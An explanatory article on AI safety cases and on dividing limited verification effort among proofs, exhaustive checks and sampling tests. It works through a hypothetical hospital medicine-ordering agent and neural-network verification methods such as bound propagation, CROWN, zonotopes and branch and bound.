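# Dividing limited verification effort in AI safety cases

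## Safety cases and the three kinds of check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The reader is usually someone with a decision to make, such as a regulator, an auditor, or the executive who approves a release.

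Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from checks. A proof method can establish that a property holds in every case, though it sometimes stops without an answer. An exhaustive method checks every case and always reaches an answer given enough time. Tests on a sample of cases give statistical support. All three require computing time and skilled people, both of which are limited.

### What a safety case contains

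A syringe pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The top claim of its safety case might be that it is safe for giving painkillers to adults on a surgical ward. The claim specifies the device, the use and the setting because a pump that is safe for adults may be dangerous for newborns. *AI safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what usually accompanies such a claim: the context of operation, the hazards and their consequences, the controls that reduce the risk, and an account of the remaining risk.

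No single measurement settles the top claim, so a safety case splits it into subclaims. For the pump, one subclaim could be that the motor never exceeds the set rate by more than 5 per cent, and another that an alarm sounds within ten seconds of a blockage. Each subclaim has its own evidence, such as test records or a proof about the control software. The argument consists of the reasons why the evidence supports each subclaim and why the subclaims together are enough for the top claim.

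Safety cases sometimes omit the argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI framework for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining how the evidence supports it. The pump's safety case needs such an explanation too, because a regulator learns little from a thousand fault-free runs on a laboratory bench until someone explains why the bench resembles the ward.

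Assumptions are conditions that the argument takes as true without checking, such as that nurses load the right drug. An engineer may knowingly make a false assumption, such as that the battery voltage is constant, because the real variation is too small to matter. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". They want whoever writes a safety case to find each one and justify that it is true enough for the decision at hand.

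A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of the argument or a piece of evidence. If the pump's bench tests used water and the drug is thicker than water, that difference is a defeater for the test evidence. The author can run a new test, redesign the pump, narrow the claim to thin liquids, or record the doubt without resolving it. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, makes searching for defeaters a regular part of the work. Under this method, the author explains why the system is safe, what could overturn that conclusion, and what risk remains. A claim's residual uncertainty is the doubt that remains about it after all the planned checks have run.

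The author also has to decide where the system begins and ends. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) carry over questions from the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls, including "What is the system?" and "How good does it have to be?" *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise builds the case around the whole system, whether the AI inside it is a narrow component or a general-purpose model. The hazards appear once somebody connects a language model to patients and a pharmacy.

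### From nuclear power to frontier AI

The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Safety cases suit regulation that sets a goal and leaves the operator to argue how its system meets it.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and both groups pointed to the record of safety cases in older industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues urged developers to start producing and sharing safety cases and to commit to using them in deployment decisions. They also asked governments to consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the subject the same year. It reasoned that models were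 then too weak to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. It planned to sketch safety cases for stronger models before anyone had built them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that much of this work uses the name "safety case" without the method. As they see it, AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing wrong and argues for release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step among many. They also warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a form for approving a decision without scrutiny. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had objected that safety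 cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start. Their criticism matters for planning checks because a check run just before release may find a fault when there is little time left to repair it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, applies at an earlier stage. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

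卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation covers alignment training, the containment of the model in a sandbox, and live monitoring. Someone from outside the training team looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to verify the case. OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. The dissent report is in effect an organised search for defeaters, and pausing the affected runs deals with those found later. OpenAI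 was still putting these steps into practice when it published them and expects to revise them.

### Specification, soundness and completeness

A specification is a precise statement of the property to be checked and the conditions under which it must hold. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a metal rod. A manufacturer can rate the rod to hold a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures, and anyone can test whether a given rod meets the rating. The post argues that language models have nothing comparable because their uses are varied and uncertain, and people keep finding new ways in which they fail.

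For a small neural network a specification can take mathematical form. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define robustness, the property that a small change to the input leaves the output unchanged, as

‖x_a − x_b‖_p ≤ Δ → y_a = y_b

Here x_a is an ordinary input, x_b is an altered one, and y_a and y_b are the network's outputs for them. The double bars denote the distance between the inputs, and p specifies how to measure it. In one widely used version, the distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The formula then means that the output stays the same if no number changes by more than Δ.

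Meng and colleagues warn against choosing a Δ that is too small or too large. A proof for a tiny Δ has little bearing on how the network performs under real disturbances, but if Δ is large, the altered input may belong to another class, making a different output correct.

A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A method can have one quality without the other. A program that prints "proved" for every property is complete, and one that always prints "don't know" is sound, but both are useless. Soundness matters more for a safety case because an unsound check may certify a false property, while an incomplete check may waste time on a true one and return "don't know".

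An exhaustive check covers every case in its stated scope and, given enough time, always reaches a verdict. In model checking, the classic example, an engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and a program explores all of them. If the allotted time runs out before the program reaches a verdict (a timeout), the property has been neither proved nor refuted. A sampling-based test is simpler. The developer runs the system on chosen or randomly drawn cases and infers its failure rate from the results.

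| Result | Sound but incomplete check | Exhaustive check | Sampling-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | The property holds in every case in scope, if the assumptions hold. | The property holds in every case in scope, if the assumptions hold. | No failure occurred in the cases run. This supports a limit on the failure rate, with some chance of error. |
| Fail | The property is false if the failing case also occurs in the real system. Otherwise this counts as "don't know". | The property is false in the system as modelled, and the check supplies a failing case. | At least one real failure exists. A claim about every case is false; a claim about a rate may still be true. |
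| Don't know | The property may be true or false. A more precise method might decide it. | Time ran out. The property may be true or false. | The sample is too small, or nobody can judge whether the outcomes were acceptable. |

A "fail" entry may be a false alarm, because proof methods usually check a simplified model, which may allow behaviour that the real system never shows. An engineer therefore replays the failing case on the real system. If the failure does not occur there, the engineer makes the model more precise and runs the check again. Meng and colleagues describe this cycle as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

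Proofs and tests also provide different information. A proof of robustness concerns the worst case, so a single bad input can make it fail. Meng and colleagues point out that such a failure does not show the developer what share of all inputs is bad. Many top claims are about that share.

### Why effort is limited

Compute is the easiest limit to measure. A developer can use its GPUs, the processors that run AI models, to train models, serve customers or check safety, and an hour of GPU time used for one can't be used for the others. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

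Time before release is a separate limit, because more hardware does not speed up every kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same month, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company intended to deploy. During the pause, staff hardened and attacked the company's research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. These pauses delay development, and Barrett and colleagues name pressure for speed as one reason safety-critical systems get less scrutiny.

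Checking also takes expert labour. Meng and colleagues note that formal verification requires a deep understanding of the system and usually costs more than testing. Specialists have to write the specification, build the model and decide whether each failing case is real. Testing needs experts too, such as a pharmacist who can tell a harmful order from an unusual one. AI can draft much of the documentation, but Barrett and colleagues warn that the result may look coherent even though nobody really understands it.

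Organisations that buy frontier AI would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, on which they could build their own, but developers do not currently make these available. Barrett and colleagues found this when they worked through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products. A hospital in the same position has to gather much of the evidence itself.

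### An agent that orders medicines

Suppose a hospital wants to let an AI agent order its medicines. A large language model reads each request, which may be a form, an email or a hurried note from a nurse, and drafts an order. A small neural network compares the quantity with past orders and flags the order for a pharmacist if the quantity looks abnormal. A rule-based program releases the order only if the medicine is on the hospital's list, the dose is below the permitted maximum and the patient has no recorded allergy to the medicine.

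The top claim is that at most 1 request in 100,000 leads to a harmful order, meaning one that would endanger a patient if the pharmacy filled it. Failing to order a medicine that a patient needs is a separate hazard and requires its own claim, since an agent that ordered nothing would satisfy this one. The claim also depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in use. A children's ward and a cancer ward send different requests, so the same agent could be within the limit on one ward and over it on the other.

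The hospital can use up to 1,000 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one GPU. One test of the whole system, from the request to the released or refused order, takes 0.01 GPU-hour, or 36 seconds.

The components suit different checks. The rules of the gate are explicit, so an engineer can write a full specification and try an exhaustive check. For the neural network, the specification might be that it flags every quantity above ten times the ward's monthly average. A sound check could prove this or return "don't know", and an exhaustive check could prove or disprove it, or run out of time. Nobody can write a comparable specification for the language model, which has to handle whatever the nurses type, so it can only be checked with tests.

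The language model could misread a request in at least two ways. It might turn 10 milligrams into 1,000. The gate would refuse that order because the dose exceeds the maximum, so a proof that the gate always enforces its limits rules out harm from this kind of error. Or the model might confuse hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. Both are on the list, the quantity is ordinary and the patient has no allergy, so the wrong medicine goes out even though the gate and the network work exactly as specified. The value of the proofs therefore depends on how often the language model makes each kind of mistake, which the hospital can learn only from tests or from use.

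If the hospital used all 1,000 GPU-hours for tests, it could run 100,000. A system exactly at the limit would produce an average of one harmful order in 100,000 tests. Each GPU-hour used for a proof attempt means 100 fewer tests, and the attempt may time out. The hospital has to decide how to divide its hours among the gate, the network and tests of the whole system. Its regulator then has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

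## Sound checks that may fail to decide

The hospital wants to prove that its small neural network flags every quantity above ten times the ward's monthly average. Too many inputs fit that description to test one at a time. A program can instead use bound propagation, which takes the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain every possible output. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if everything in that range satisfies the claim, the network must satisfy it too. But the calculated range may be wider than the true one and include bad values that the network never produces, in which case the program returns "don't know".

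### Intervals and straight lines

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two such neurons and a single input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

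The output y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the safety case needs only the weaker claim that y is at most 1.5.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the check returns "don't know". The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it stores only the lowest and highest values for each neuron, not the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

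Straight lines preserve that connection. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the ReLU never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, which gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the program adds the two lines, the x terms cancel and y ≤ 1 remains. This proves the claim.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) points out that a ReLU is easy to represent exactly if its input never changes sign, because it then either passes the input on unchanged or returns zero. Only neurons whose input may be positive or negative need to be approximated with a line, which reduces precision.

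The CROWN family of methods uses straight-line bounds on large networks. The program works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. It multiplies through the weights until it has a formula in the original inputs. It inserts the extreme values of those inputs last, so that shared terms can cancel first.

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps to improve the bound. β-CROWN adds a way to split the problem into parts, which can turn the method into an exhaustive check. α,β-CROWN, the verifier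 that combines them, came first among the 13 tools listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. In the two-neuron network, x is one such unknown. The first neuron becomes x/2 + 1/4, plus or minus 1/4, and the second becomes −x/2 + 1/4, plus or minus 1/4. Their sum is 1/2 plus or minus 1/2, so y lies between 0 and 1. But each uncertain ReLU adds another unknown, and a deep network accumulates thousands. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, recommends limiting their number to keep verification fast, for example by occasionally removing some. After removing unknowns, the program has to widen the range to stay sound.

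### What precision costs and what depth does to it

Tighter bounds take more computation because the program has to track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Running a network of ten layers with 1,000 neurons each takes about 10 million multiplications, and interval arithmetic takes roughly twice that. To carry lines back from all the neurons of one layer through an earlier one, the program multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, which takes a billion multiplications. Doing this for all 45 pairs of layers takes about 45 billion. α-CROWN repeats much of this work each time it adjusts the slopes.

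For a network of this size, a GPU can still calculate one set of line bounds in under a second, while one test of the hospital's whole system takes 36 seconds. The hospital can therefore try intervals and lines on its small network using almost no compute, though writing the specification will take far longer than running them.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit for larger networks, because standard programs for interval and CROWN bounds keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single GPU. The paper adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several GPUs.

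The bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose an engineer rescales the output of the two-neuron network to 2y − 1, which again lies between −1 and 1, and feeds it into a second copy of the network. The true maximum is still 1, but the upper bound from interval arithmetic doubles with each copy, reaching 4 after the second, 8 after the third and 1,024 after the tenth.

Lines are less prone to this, but they depend on the ranges calculated for earlier layers. If an earlier step had overestimated the range of x as −3 to 3, the two lines would be (x + 3)/2 and (3 − x)/2. They would add up to 3, so the proof that y is at most 1.5 would fail.

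A more precise method doesn't always help. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares intervals with zonotopes, the more precise method, on recurrent networks, which process a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and update an internal state at each step. The experiment altered one token slightly and measured how large an alteration each method could certify as the token moved further back in the text. On two older designs, GRU and LSTM, the interval bounds collapsed. The zonotopes took as much computation as 19 and 35 interval runs. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, the alteration they could certify was still at least a tenth of its original size on none of the 50 GRU documents and on 24 per cent of the LSTM ones. On two other designs, whose state updates suit interval arithmetic, the interval bounds did not collapse.

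### Proof length against certified accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of the trade-off. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They could run all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent.

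They first worked out how the networks solve the task. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each token a weight and mixes information from the tokens according to those weights. In these networks, each number received about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The networks then copied the number with the most weight, which was nearly always the largest.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. They measured proof length as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) needed to compute the guarantee.

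| Proof strategy | FLOPs (approx.) | Certified accuracy | Ratio to true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 0.95 |
| Also use worst-case shortcuts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 0.70 |
| The same, without keeping shared terms together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 0.35 |

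The second strategy checks only a set of simpler inputs and calculates their shared parts only once. In the input 12, 40, 7, 23, for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 23. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, the network must be right on this input if it is right on all the simpler ones made from 40, 23 and one of the other two numbers. The proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

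Moving from the second strategy to the third saves much less than the previous step and loses more accuracy. The third strategy is 16 times shorter than the second, and its certified accuracy is 25 points lower. It uses the worst case for whatever it does not calculate exactly. In its simplest form, it has the same flaw as interval arithmetic, because two parts of the calculation can use different worst-case values for the same number. Gross and colleagues rearranged the sum to keep most of the shared part together, which doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

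Understanding the network made short proofs possible, and the quality of the understanding affected the result. Some of the shortest proofs assume that the attention weights depend only on the size of each number. This is nearly true in all the networks, but closer to true in some than in others. Proofs of the same length tended to certify a higher accuracy in networks where the assumption fitted better. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about two-fifths of the variation between networks (R² = 0.41).

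Small errors limited how far the researchers could shorten the proofs. When they simplified each of four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that the reason such errors don't build up in a real network often has no short explanation. If so, a short proof can't show that the total error stays small. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the result would no longer be a proof.

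These results, like the hospital's top claim, concern a rate over all inputs. A certified accuracy of 95.3 per cent would still allow 4,700 errors in 100,000 requests, and the hospital can accept only one. An impressive research proof can therefore still be far too loose to support the claim.

Later work has done more to assess the method than to scale it up. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four approaches to explaining neural networks against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. Jaburi had contributed part of a proof to the original study. Gross and colleagues had tested another 604 models on lists of different lengths, but all their networks had one layer and lacked standard parts of a language model. Researchers have since attempted proofs on real language models, but these cover much narrower claims.

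### Bounds for language models

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both vary, then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the three minimums already add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token must have the largest weight.

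Much recent work tries to preserve precision at this step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, point out that existing verifiers bound softmax without considering how the network uses the result. They prove that the exact worst case always occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, which narrows the search. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention.

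*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) describes an earlier verifier, DeepT, whose bounds were tight enough to certify that transformers kept their answer on long sequences no matter which synonyms replaced the words. Trying every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

Zhang and colleagues then studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They asked whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same when every number in the input representation changes slightly. The table gives the percentage of cases each method certified. The "no failure found" column shows how many cases had no failure that a deliberate search could find, which is the most any sound method could certify.

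| Part of the model | Intervals | CROWN | Zonotope-based method | No failure found | Seconds per case, zonotope-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 52.3 | 43.5 | 70.2 | 72.7 | about 5 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 26.9 | 0.2 | 47.9 | 78.1 | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 10.7 | 0.8 | 41.1 | 90.9 | about 2,700 |

The new method certifies nearly everything that could be certified in the first layer, but leaves a gap of 30 percentage points in the second. CROWN does worse than plain intervals in all three rows. Zhang and colleagues attribute CROWN's collapse in the second layer to the way it propagates linear bounds backward through softmax.

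The second-layer figures for the new method are not strict proofs. To get past the first layer, the method replaces the earlier part of the network with a simpler approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimated this allowance from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They also derived a strict allowance, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. That is good evidence, but a safety case should list it with the tests.

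The same caution applies to their result for the model's final output. The predicted next token stayed ahead of the 19 other leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, but ahead of the whole vocabulary in 20. The input changes were also very small, about 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. A typing error in a nurse's note replaces at least one whole token, which is a far larger change than these results cover.

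Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained sound bounds on several language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, by taking one layer at a time. They studied the simplified networks that researchers use to read a model's internal state as a short list of labelled features, such as "pathogen". An auditor who relies on the labels needs to know how far the simplified network can depart from the real one when someone rewords the input. Ladner and Althoff proved an upper limit on the largest discrepancy and got a lower limit by searching for inputs that produced large discrepancies. In GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers. A rise in the upper limit alone could come from a loose calculation, but the rise in the lower limit shows that the simplified networks do become less faithful.

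Training with verification in mind can also make the property easier to prove. Retraining the simplified network for one layer of GPT-2 in this way lowered the proven limit on the discrepancy by about 90 per cent. A developer who plans for a proof before training may therefore need much less compute to complete it afterwards.

Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". At each layer, their bounds hold for a set of internal states that they built around sampled examples. To join the layers into one proof, they would have to show that everything leaving one layer falls within the set assumed for the next. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the assumed set was about five times too small.

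For the language model that reads the hospital's requests, proof is a poor use of the budget. At 2,700 seconds per case, the rate for GPT-2 medium, 1,000 GPU-hours would cover 1,333 cases, each limited to one attention layer and tiny changes to one input. The same hours would cover 100,000 tests of the whole system.

### What a "don't know" is worth

The two-neuron network's output y never exceeds 1.5, but interval arithmetic could not decide whether this was true. It would also fail to decide whether y stays at or below 0.9, which is false because y is 1 when x is 1. The undecided result reflects how coarse the arithmetic is and is not evidence that the network is dangerous.

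An undecided check doesn't count as proof either. A regulator could borrow the verification competition's scoring rule, as set up by Ladner and colleagues. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a real counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. One false verdict cancels 15 correct ones, so a tool that can't decide scores best by returning "unknown". A developer who expects regulators to treat "unknown" as failure has an incentive to avoid that result and may attempt only easy proofs.

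An undecided claim deserves a closer look when the method usually succeeds on true claims of that kind. In the second layer of GPT-2, the search found failures in 21.9 per cent of the cases. CROWN left almost every case undecided, so the share of failures among its undecided cases was also about 22 per cent, and an undecided result gave no information about whether a case was a failure. The zonotope-based method certified nearly half the cases, and at least 42 per cent of those it left undecided were real failures.

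A failed attempt can still prove something useful. Interval arithmetic proved that y is at most 2, which may be enough for another part of the argument. Suppose the hospital's network flags an order when its score is above zero. For quantities above ten times the monthly average, the program proves only that the score is at least −0.2, which does not settle the claim. It might still prove that the score is above zero for quantities above fourteen times the average. The hospital could then claim that the network flags every order above this higher threshold, if the maximum dose at the gate covers the quantities in between.

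Searching for a bad input, as Ladner and Althoff did, helps the hospital decide what to do next. If the lowest score the search finds is −0.1, the claim is false and the hospital has to repair the network. If the lowest is 0.3, the true minimum lies between −0.2 and 0.3. The hospital can then use more compute to get tighter bounds, retrain the network to make it easier to verify, or split the range of inputs and bound each part separately. Until one of these succeeds, the safety case should record the claim as unproved, along with the method, the bound it reached and the compute it used.

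## Exhaustive checks and what they cost

When a check over the whole range of inputs is inconclusive, splitting the range and checking each part separately can settle it. If the checking program keeps splitting, it eventually proves the property for every part or finds a counterexample. The computation required depends on the number of parts, which differs enormously between a rule-based gate, a small neural network and a language model.

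### Running every case

The simplest exhaustive check runs every case. Suppose the hospital's list has 2,000 medicines, the gate accepts doses in whole milligrams up to 10,000, and the patient either has a recorded allergy to the medicine or does not. That makes 2,000 × 10,000 × 2 = 40 million combinations. A program that tries a million per second finishes in 40 seconds, and the hospital then knows that the gate never releases an order that breaks one of its three rules.

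Each additional yes-or-no fact about the patient doubles the number of cases. If the rules also depended on 30 such facts, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, the same program would need more than 1,300 years to get through them all. Engineers avoid this by grouping cases that the rules treat alike. If a rule only compares the dose with a maximum, every dose below the maximum takes the same path through the program, and one check can cover all of them.

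Communication protocols can also have a finite number of cases. Suppose the gate and the pharmacy's computer each have ten internal states and exchange five kinds of message over a channel that holds at most three messages. The system has 15,600 possible states. A model checker can visit each one and confirm, for example, that the pharmacy never fills a cancelled order. The guarantee is bounded, because a channel that held four messages would need a new check. Ten such computers would have 10 billion combinations of internal states, before counting messages.

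A neural network has too many possible inputs to check one by one. A network with five inputs, each stored as a 32-bit number, has about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations of input values, so a verifier has to check them in groups.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into parts and calculates a bound for each. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this works. With x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic could prove only that y is at most 2. Now split the range at x = 0:

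- If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1.

In each of the two parts, one neuron always returns zero, so interval arithmetic now gives the exact maximum. Because the two parts cover the whole range, this proves that y never exceeds 1.

The method can also disprove a claim. The bound of 1 neither proves nor disproves the false claim that y is at most 0.9, so the program runs the network on a few inputs. At x = 1 the output is 1, which is a counterexample, so the search ends.

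*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the general procedure and shows that several earlier verifiers are versions of it. The program calculates a sound bound for a part and drops that part if the bound is good enough. Otherwise it searches the part for an input that breaks the claim, and if it finds none, it splits the part again.

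A program can split either the range of an input or the behaviour of a neuron, treating the neuron's input as positive in one part and negative in the other. In the two-neuron network, the split at zero does both. Bunel and colleagues use a slightly larger example in which the two can differ:

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the claim is that y is always above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8. Halving the range of x₁ raises the bound to −6, and halving the range of x₂ as well raises it to −4, which proves the claim with four parts. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ proves it with two parts, provided the program uses the sign when it bounds both neurons, because one neuron then returns zero and the other returns at most 4.

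Splitting input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. A small colour image supplies 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) explains why this procedure always finishes. A network has a finite number of neurons, so the program can eventually fix the sign of every neuron's input. The network is then linear on that part of the input space, and the program can find its exact minimum there. This gives either a proof for that part or a real counterexample.

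They also changed the order of the search so that the program first visits the parts most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 test problems, this was up to 80 times faster than existing methods. It helped most when the property was false, because the program has to prove every part of a true property whatever the order.

### Doubling and NP-completeness

A neuron is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Splitting on one undecided neuron makes two parts, splitting both parts on a second makes four, and k undecided neurons can require 2ᵏ parts. With 300 undecided neurons, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ parts.

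Real searches usually stop far short of this. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. One property concerned the score a network gives to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. Each successful proof took about 37,000 splits on average, and the deepest nesting averaged 47 splits. A full tree of that depth would have 140 trillion parts. Fixing one neuron narrows the possible inputs of others, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest.

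The same paper contains a proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. Here the solution is a counterexample, which takes one run of the network to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

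The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause in the 3-SAT puzzle, the network computes 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is, then adds up the results. Deciding whether the sum can equal the number of clauses is the same as solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any in NP) for networks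 with a single hidden layer and one output. An exhaustive check may therefore not finish on time even if the network has a simple design.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not determine how long a particular network will take to check. In the 2026 verification competition, four tools decided all 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, according to Ladner and colleagues. ACAS Xu also became much easier to check. In 2017, Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of the properties and timed out on another. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each. GPUs helped, but so did better algorithms. For example, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new technique in α,β-CROWN, which discards regions early,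 cut the running time by more than half on one kind of controller check.

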